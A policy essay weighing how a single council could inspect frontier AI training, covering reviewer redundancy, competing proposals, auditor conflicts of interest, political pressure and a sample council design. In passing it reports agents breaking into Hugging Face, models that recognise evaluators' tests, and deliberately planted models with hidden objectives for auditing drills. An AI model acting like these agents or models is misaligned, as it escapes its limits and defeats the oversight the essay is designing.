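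Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of treaties on trade, climate and the environment. They concluded that whether a central body does better depends on its design, and that a badly designed one could be worse than several separate bodies because it would hinder better attempts. They studied the case for a global institution with countries as members, but most of their arguments also apply to a national council.

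### What one council could do

A council that saw inside every frontier company could compare them. Suppose it ran the same honesty test on checkpoints from five companies. If all five models became less honest during reinforcement learning, the likely cause would be a method the companies shared. If only one did, the council would look at that company's tasks and scoring rules. It might also notice that several companies had bought flawed training tasks from the same supplier.

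Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that rival companies risk an antitrust investigation if they exchange such findings directly, so they need an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already plays this role to some extent, but it can't make its members share anything.

One council would also need fewer experts. Cihon and colleagues observe that separate institutions must each hire machine learning specialists, who are scarce. If an inspection team needed one specialist in each of eight kinds of training work, five separate bodies would need at least 40 people, while one council could send the same eight to each company in turn. The real saving would be smaller, because a single team would reach some companies too late.

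Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged countries to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to resolve this conflict with climate policy. In AI, one body might order a company to keep transcripts for inspectors while another orders it to delete them to protect privacy.

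Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want a single system led by the United States instead of a patchwork. Their agreement is weak evidence that a single system would be safer, because one set of rules is cheaper for companies to follow whether or not the rules are good.

### What one council would put at risk

A single council would be cheaper to lobby, because a company would have to win over only one institution. Cihon and colleagues add, however, that having several bodies favors the richest companies and countries, since only they can afford to send people to every meeting.

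Ball worries less about AI companies influencing a central regulator than about pressure from everyone whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and the media. He expects them to press the regulator to slow AI down or to require a licensed professional to check its work. He would rather have legislatures settle these conflicts openly. This is a good argument against a regulator with a broad remit, but lawyers would gain little from capturing a council that could act only on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

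A mistake by a single council would affect every company at once. If its deception test were flawed, all frontier models would pass the same flawed test. Researchers still disagree about basic questions, such as how reliably emergent misalignment occurs, so the council would sometimes impose one side's view on everyone.

Central institutions can be slow to change course, too. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A national council could revise its tests much faster, but only a legislature could change the council's powers. Cihon and colleagues suggest laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

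The council would also hold every company's secrets. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI officials and a digital policy expert, warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier lab would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". They don't cite a break-in at a comparable body, but Ball mentions a related case in which Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through the wiretapping systems that US law requires phone companies to maintain for the police.

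Dividing the secrets among several bodies would limit the damage from each breach but make a breach more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that any overseer has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year. One council would then have a 5% chance of exposing all five companies. Five overseers with one company each would have a 23% chance of at least one breach, but each breach would expose only one company. The average number of companies exposed would be the same, 0.25 a year. If three overseers each inspected all five companies to provide second opinions, the chance that at least one of them exposed everything would rise to 14%.

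Even if inspectors left weights and training data on the companies' premises, the council's own notes would be worth stealing, especially if they described weaknesses the companies had not yet fixed.

### How much would extra reviewers help?

According to Cihon and colleagues, a patchwork of bodies would fail as badly as a central one only if all of them failed at once. How likely that is depends on whether they tend to fail for the same reasons. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much shared causes matter.

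If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that three reviewers all miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 93.6%.

Now suppose that each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, and that any one of them can block a release. All three approve a safe model with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so they wrongly block 27.1% of safe models. If 10 models in every 100 are flawed, a single reviewer lets 4 flawed models through and blocks 9 safe ones. Three reviewers with vetoes let through fewer than one flawed model on average, but block 24 safe ones.

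The figure of 93.6% is probably too optimistic, because AI reviewers would share blind spots. Many would use the same published tests, and a model that recognises one reviewer's test may well recognise the others'. Experienced evaluators are also scarce, so the same organisations tend to work with several developers. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose 25% of flaws are undetectable to every reviewer. A reviewer who finds 60% of all flaws must then find 80% of the detectable ones. Three such reviewers together find 99.2% of the detectable flaws, but that is only 74.4% of all flaws, and adding more reviewers could not raise the total above 75%.

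| Flaws that no reviewer can detect | Found by one reviewer | Found by at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 93.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 86.7% |
| 25% | 60% | 74.4% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |

Three bodies that use the same methods may therefore add little except delay. One council could do better by having two or three teams examine a model in different ways, without seeing each other's results until all had reported. But colleagues may be reluctant to contradict each other, as the examiners at SVB were.

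Separating the power to raise an alarm from the power to block a model would also help. Suppose that any of the three reviewers, with unrelated errors, can raise an alarm, but one body decides what to do about it. If that body correctly dismisses 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, it stops 84% of flawed models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. Both figures are better than a single reviewer's. Outside evaluators could supply some of the alarms, as long as they could see enough of the training and the council had to answer them.

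### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a central body for the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

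The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. This test would catch dangerous models that a computing threshold would miss, but a council could not use it to decide which training runs to watch.

At first, companies would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret tests of its own so that companies couldn't train their models to pass. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

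This is much less than full insight. The proposal doesn't give the body a right to see training data, checkpoints or staff, and 30 days would be too short for many of the experiments that make such access useful. The proposal would also miss problems that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) also gives the case against FINRA as a model. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA labelled no firms in its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG may benefit from disputes with brokers, but its finding fits a wider complaint that FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it.

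Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wants a clear plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis writes that this could happen quickly once the tests work, but he doesn't say who would decide whether they work. Companies that would rather keep the tests voluntary could delay the change by continuing to find faults in them. A law could prevent this by setting a date for the tests to become compulsory.

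Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work. Organisations without industry money would define what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would do the testing. They also want access to models that companies use only internally, and want certification to cover a company's processes and monitoring instead of a model at a single moment. These changes would bring the body closer to full insight, though dividing the work would make it less central.

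Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and the SEC would supervise. The White House's later steps were looser. When it announced its Accord with AI companies in September, the vice president said the administration preferred working with them to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of an AI task force that also includes Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

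Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). But none of the December commitments that Stan lists creates a shared body. Under the Accord, each of the six companies will hire its own auditor, and so far there are no licences to hold the auditors to a common standard.

### Ball's licensed certifiers

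Ball deliberately proposes several bodies. In his plan, a legislature would create a small commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the companies that chose to join it. The commission could investigate certifiers and revoke their licences, but could not write general rules for AI.

In return for joining, a company would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for wrongful harm) when a customer caused the harm by misusing its model. Ball compares AI to the telephone, since people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He also thinks judges and juries would write poor technical standards because they see one unusual case at a time. The protection would not apply if the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a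 model. OpenAI therefore could not have used it against claims over the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the plan says that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball admits this penalty is blunt. It may be too blunt to use, because a commission would hesitate to expose two or three of the largest AI companies to lawsuits over a failure at another. A smaller penalty, such as a ban on taking new clients, would be more credible.

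Private testers have failed in this way before. Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that credit rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and were paid by the banks that sold them. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and other products. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, so who pays can't be the only difference between the two cases. If a tester certifies an unsafe toaster, the fault may soon cause a fire and damage the tester's reputation, whereas a flaw in an AI model could stay hidden for years.

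The plan also depends on companies wanting the protection. The protection's value depends on how courts would otherwise treat misuse claims, which nobody knows yet. A company that kept its best model for internal research would gain nothing from the protection, because it would have no customers to misuse the model. Ball sees the voluntary design as a fair test of whether his system works better than ordinary lawsuits, but a company with something to hide could stay out.

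People harmed by a certified company's model might get no compensation, since the customer who misused it may have no money. Ball suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. For larger harms, courts might presume that the company was careful unless the victims proved otherwise.

Each company would normally have only one certifier, so its models would not get several reviewers. The plan therefore gains none of the extra detection in the example above, and no certifier could compare all the companies. Its advantages are that certifiers could try different methods and a bad one would affect only its own clients. A certifier could demand full insight, but a rival could offer a cheaper audit by asking for less.

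Congress has taken up a version of the idea. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on audits by independent verification organisations, and the FRONTIER Act of July would have the government license those organisations.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A national council can make inspection a condition of selling a model in its country, whoever built it. Hassabis would apply his tests to foreign and open models as well as American ones. Kahn suggests the result could become a global standard, since many countries' drug regulators already rely heavily on decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration.

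ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that it is less clear why China would go along with an American body. Full insight into training would be harder to obtain than a test of the finished model. The Chinese government would probably not let a company give its code and training records to an American council, just as the US government would probably not let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI. The council would have to settle for testing the finished models of most foreign developers, and those tests would not cover models that foreign armies build for themselves.

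Foreign competition also limits how long a council can delay domestic companies. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A 30-day review would cause little delay if it ran alongside a company's own tests. A pause in training would cause more, so the council would need a stronger reason for one.

Open-weight models are easier to inspect than other foreign models but harder to control. Once a developer publishes the weights, a council anywhere can study the model's internal activity and fine-tune copies without permission. It would still lack the training data and checkpoints, but it could learn a good deal about the model's dangers and warn people who might be attacked. It could also order local websites to remove the model, though copies would remain elsewhere.

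Developers can't guarantee the safeguards on an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove them. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open-weight frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but accepted that this could change. The council should therefore test domestic developers' models without safeguards before the weights are published, because they can't be recalled afterward.

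### What an international council would need

An international council would need a way to reward countries for taking part. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each country's rules met a common standard, and an agreement under which countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced AI chips. To enforce this, the participants would give every such chip a unique identity, track who held it and carry out random audits. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many of the steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world. Each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

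Such an agency could mostly inspect national councils instead of companies, so it would need access to fewer secrets. Governments would find this easier to accept, but a government could get its own council to help hide a project. The agency would therefore also need some right to inspect data centres, including undeclared ones, as the nuclear inspectors' experience in Iraq suggests.

Strict rules tend to keep countries out. Cihon and colleagues describe how negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later withdrew anyway. An AI agency that both the United States and China were willing to join might have very little power. The United States could start with its allies, but Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of an industry-funded American body, and propose reserving seats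 for allied governments from the beginning.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and the chip agreement may not work for that long. Ball argues that American export controls have already pushed China to invest more in making its own advanced chips, and that the controls will stop working once it succeeds. If he is right, an agency that depends on chips would have to win China's agreement while China still needed to import them.

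## How could members be kept free of bias?

Any council, national or international, would depend on its members and inspectors. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of how regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. A company may gain or lose billions from a single decision, so it works hard to influence the regulator, while each member of the public loses so little from a lenient decision that hardly anyone fights it.

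Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees, rarely takes bribery. An inspector may depend on the company for money, hope to work there one day, or share its staff's outlook. A government can also use a council for its own purposes. The two dangers call for different safeguards. Letting ministers dismiss members easily makes a council harder for a company to capture for long, but much easier for ministers to control.

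### Who pays the inspectors

The credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before 2008 had to compete for the issuing banks' fees. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion on a planned security and hire the most generous. An agency that tightened its standards lost business to the others. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that grade.

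The fees were not the only cause, because the agencies also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of money. One found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

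Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

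The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues picked about half at random, 233 according to 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
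- A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below that limit. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings had been 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the reform closed 50% to 70% of that gap. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

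Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This is the most useful result for an AI council, because it suggests that the same people can behave well or badly depending on who hires, pays and checks them. It also counts against relying on rotation alone, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit. Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, and warn that the results may not hold in other sectors.

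The reform would be harder to copy in AI. Random assignment was meaningful because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas a council might have three qualified teams and five companies. Audits would also be harder to check. A second agency can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two competent teams could study the same model and honestly disagree about whether it is deceptive.

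Repeat checks would still be worth having. If a second team repeated a random fifth of all findings, an inspector who softened one finding would have an 80% chance of escaping a check. The chance that none of the softened findings is checked falls to about 33% (0.8⁵) for an inspector who softens five, and to 11% for one who softens ten. On the earlier estimate of 18 investigators for 30 studies a year, repeating six studies would take about four more people.

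The council could also plant problems for its inspectors to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A council could fine-tune a copy of a model to pursue a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did, and mix it in with the real checkpoints. This would reveal careless or incapable inspectors. It would be less likely to catch an inspector who was lenient towards a particular company, unless the inspector believed the copy was that company's work.

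### How AI evaluators are funded now

No arrangement among AI evaluators in 2026 comes close to the Gujarat reform. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to a company reviewing itself, the next to a second team under the same managers, and the next to a separate organisation that the company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor that has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company.

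Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists Apollo's safeguards, which include refusing fees that depend on the result, refusing other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and barring staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it free access to their models.

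A fixed fee does not solve the problem, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract or invitation if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues make this point and note that in other industries an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same from each would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. There are not that many frontier developers, so a specialist auditor would have to find other work or accept a looser limit.

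Several proposals would pay auditors from a shared pool instead of having AI companies pay them directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a federal clearing house that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide who audits whom. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund on the grounds that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar anyone who defines "safe" from receiving industry money.

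These plans would stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. But the clearing house's fees would be voluntary, and companies are good at defeating compulsory versions. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law called for a study instead, and issuers still choose and pay their own agencies.

### Past and future employers

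Drug regulation offers the best evidence on experts with ties to industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to vote on whether a drug is safe and effective, and many of the specialists have worked for drug companies. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members stood aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would never have reversed the majority.

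Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a larger study in 2014 of nearly 1,400 committee members over 15 years. Members with a financial tie only to the drug's maker voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with about 52% for members with no ties. The bias was strongest among those who sat on the maker's own advisory boards. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no bias. Her data can't rule out that companies hire specialists who already like their drugs, but the pattern suggests that ties to a single company bias members more than ties to several.

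Rewards can also come after the vote. Of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA, about 40 later received more than $10,000 from the makers of the drugs they had voted on, or from competitors, according to a 2018 investigation by the journal *Science*. Members can't list a payment on a disclosure form before the meeting if nobody has offered it yet.

An AI inspector would have much more to gain from a future employer than most of these doctors did. Research on government officials who leave for industry gives mixed results, however. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who left for law firms that defend companies against the agency had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively.

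The council should worry more about inspectors leaving for the companies they inspect than for universities, other regulators or law firms. Law firms presumably want to hire lawyers who have shown that they can win. An AI company would also value an inspector's skill, but it would have less reason to hire one who had embarrassed it.

A long ban on moving to AI companies could deter good candidates. If an inspector earns $300,000 and could earn $1 million at an AI company, a two-year ban costs the inspector up to $1.4 million. The council could pay people through the ban or raise salaries, but higher pay only helps if someone also checks their conduct. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

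### The AEF-1 rules and their gaps

AI evaluators have their own written rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's letter on access, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, payment may not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so an evaluator that follows the standard also leads the group that wrote it.

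Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, has criticised the Forum in two essays. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, which fund evaluators, while staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the inspection of oil companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists what that standard misses.

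| Tie | Under AEF-1 | A stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| A recent job or consultancy | Evaluators state whether staff work for the company or a direct competitor at the same time as the evaluation | The scientific journal *PNAS* counts ties from the previous 48 months |
| Talks about a job | No specific question | The inspector reports the talks and leaves the case |
| Shares given to a brother or sister | No specific question | Relatives' shares count as the inspector's own |
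| A competitor's control of the evaluator | Evaluators disclose a competitor's shares, but the ban on control does not cover competitors | On two American heart associations' panels, members with ties to a competitor may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it |
| Donors who own shares in AI companies | No specific question | Evaluators publish their donors' holdings |

Some of these gaps have already mattered. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, although the checklist recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. Another METR evaluator worked on a report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now has access to OpenAI's training runs. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

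These are fair criticisms of the checklist, and a council should close all the gaps in the table. They are weaker evidence that the evaluations were biased, because Bak-Coleman gives no example of a conflict changing a finding. For the job talks, he links to METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. METR's internal policy also sets a broader test than AEF-1. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details of a conflict. The AI Evaluator Forum acknowledged in its letter that much more work on standards was necessary.

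Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from hoping to be invited back. Only a legal right of access would.

### Can the council do without former employees?

Most people who can interpret training records learned to do so at an AI company, and many still own shares in one. Nguyen and colleagues write that the relevant expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. A council that excluded everyone with past ties to AI companies might be impartial but unable to understand the records.

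In 2007, Congress limited how often the FDA could let experts with conflicts of interest sit on its advisory committees. Congress removed the limit in 2012, after complaints that the committees lacked expertise.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor owns no shares in the company and everyone else involved discloses theirs. If requiring a long gap between jobs would exclude too many people, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. The lead auditor would sign the findings. Research on financial audits suggests that signing improves the findings, and it also makes it riskier for the lead auditor to serve as a front for somebody else.

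The council could also let former employees inspect any company except the one they worked for. If its 18 investigators came equally from five companies, each company would still have about 14 potential inspectors who had never worked there. This rule would not stop an inspector from judging OpenAI while owning shares in Anthropic, so the council would have to ban inspectors from owning shares in any frontier developer. Former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. An independent trustee could hold the shares until they were sold, but the inspector would still know what they were and which decisions would raise their value.

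### People who think alike

An inspector who has no shares in an AI company and no job offer from one can still be biased by personal ties to its staff. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to be as independent as accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

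Friendship makes it unpleasant to accuse someone of carelessness. A shared outlook is harder to notice, because people who read the same papers tend to find the same assumptions obvious. It does not always favour the companies. Many AI evaluators entered the field because they feared a catastrophe, which may lead them to predict one too readily and be slow to notice discrimination or harm to workers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that ignored concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. Bak-Coleman, unlike most evaluators, regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as crank claims, and a council might benefit from having someone like him on it.

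There is some evidence that a single member with different politics can make a panel less biased. The legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied American appeals courts, where three judges decide each case. When established legal doctrine required an outcome the majority's party would dislike, panels that included a judge from the other party followed the doctrine almost twice as often as panels without one. Judges seem less likely to make a weak argument when a colleague might expose it in a dissent.

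Mixed panels are slower, and a council could easily appoint a token sceptic whom everyone ignores. The council could also reduce bias in particular tests by removing company names from transcripts before inspectors grade them. This would only partly work, because a model's answers often show which company made it.

The council's software could also share the companies' blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits is likely to miss the same faults, and that a language model used as a judge tends to prefer text it would have written. If a council used models to read training data, they should come from at least two developers, excluding the one under inspection where possible.

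### Pressure from governments

A government can influence a council by choosing its members, controlling its budget and threatening to dismiss members. In the United States, the threat of dismissal became much stronger in June 2026. Since 1914, the law had allowed a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

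The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled a 1935 precedent and held that Congress can't limit the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. In a separate, narrower ruling, the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before dismissing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI council could hardly count on the same treatment as the central bank.

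A federal council that could block a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could dismiss its members for an unwelcome finding, even if they had fixed terms. The ruling that allows such dismissals has a democratic justification, because voters can hold a president responsible for what the executive does, and members nobody could remove might halt a major industry without answering to anyone. But it leaves an American council without the usual legal protection against political pressure.

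Congress could instead put the council in the legislative branch. The head of Congress's auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such a council could therefore inspect training and report on it, but only another body could stop a training run or a release.

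The Federation of American Scientists instead proposes leaving the technical work to private auditors under federal oversight. This would put one more layer between a president and an inspector, but a president could still exert pressure by dismissing the officials who accredit the auditors. A president could also dismiss the SEC commissioners who would supervise a standards body of the kind Hassabis proposes. A state such as California could create a council whose members no president could dismiss, though its governor or legislature might be able to.

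### Who decides what counts as neutral?

China's content rules show how a government can use model approval to control political speech. The United States has taken a milder approach by setting rules for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can comply by disclosing documents such as its instructions to the model and its test results, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the weights.

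The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Its rule about neutrality thus contains a contested political judgement, which a later government could replace with a different one. The order applies only to government purchases, but it could also affect the models other customers use, because a developer may not want to train a separate model for the government.

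The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in memo M-26-04. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* objects that if agencies rely on companies' own tests, they only move the problem of self-certification to a later step. Forum AI sells evaluations, so it would benefit from a stricter rule, but a council with full insight could do this checking without a commercial interest.

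No council could certify that a model has no values, though. Fine-tuning teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, and somebody has to choose which, even if the preferred answer is a refusal. Suppose a council places answers about taxation on a scale from 0 to 10, with one main party at 2, the other at 8, the average voter at 6 and the average economist at 4. A model that answers at 5 is neutral between the parties, but below the average voter and above the average economist. More data can't settle which of these the council should use as the centre. On some questions, the evidence also supports one party's position, and then a model can't be both truthful and midway between the parties.

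The council can test whether a model treats matching requests alike, for example by asking it to write a speech for each side of a debate and comparing how often it refuses. Anthropic published a test of this kind in 2025 with 1,350 pairs of requests. Small differences take many requests to detect. If a model refuses 5% of requests from one side and 8% from the other, the council needs about 1,050 requests from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone must still decide which requests match, and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about that.

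The council can also check whether a company trained its model on the values it declared. An inspector could compare the model's constitution with the instructions to crowd workers and the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning. If the company promised balance on abortion in the constitution but its scoring rules rewarded one side's arguments, the company would have misled its customers, whichever side it favoured.

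Finally, the council can find out who asked for a change. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A council with access to the change records and staff could find out who made the change and whether an owner, advertiser or government had asked for it.

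### A worked design

A national council could have nine members, four of them with experience of training or testing large models. The other five would have to be people who had never worked for a frontier developer or owned shares in one, so specialists would be in a minority, as on Britain's embryo authority. A nominating committee drawn from universities, consumer groups, unions and industry would publish a shortlist, and a government that chose someone else would have to explain why. The committee could still favour people like its own members. Outsiders can also acquire new interests once in office. Nguyen and colleagues describe worries about this "composition drift" at FINRA, where public representatives outnumber the industry's. Members should therefore declare their interests every year.

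Each member would serve one nine-year term, with one seat falling vacant each year. A government in office for four years would then fill four of the nine seats, one short of a majority. With six-year terms, it would fill six of the nine. Because members couldn't be reappointed, they would have no reason to please the government to win a second term. But AI changes so quickly that the specialists' knowledge would go out of date over nine years, so the inspectors under them should serve for about three years. In the United States, these rules would not stop a president from dismissing members of a council with executive power, but a law could at least require the president to publish the reasons.

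A compulsory levy on frontier developers would fund the council, and the legislature would fix the amount five years ahead. Ninety staff at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $45 million a year, and another $55 million could pay for computing. If five companies shared the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The legislature should set the total before dividing it, because if the levy rose with the amount of training, the council would lose income whenever it stopped a run. A hostile legislature could still cut the budget after the five years.

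Members and inspectors would own no shares in any frontier developer and would stay out of cases involving an employer or client from the previous four years. If they discussed a job with a developer, they would report it at once and leave that developer's cases. For two years after leaving the council, they could not work for a developer they had inspected, and would receive part of their salary in return. A public register would list ties to employers, donors and close relatives. A second team would repeat the work behind a randomly chosen fifth of the findings. These rules would catch most financial conflicts but not personal bias, such as an inspector's admiration or contempt for a company's founder.

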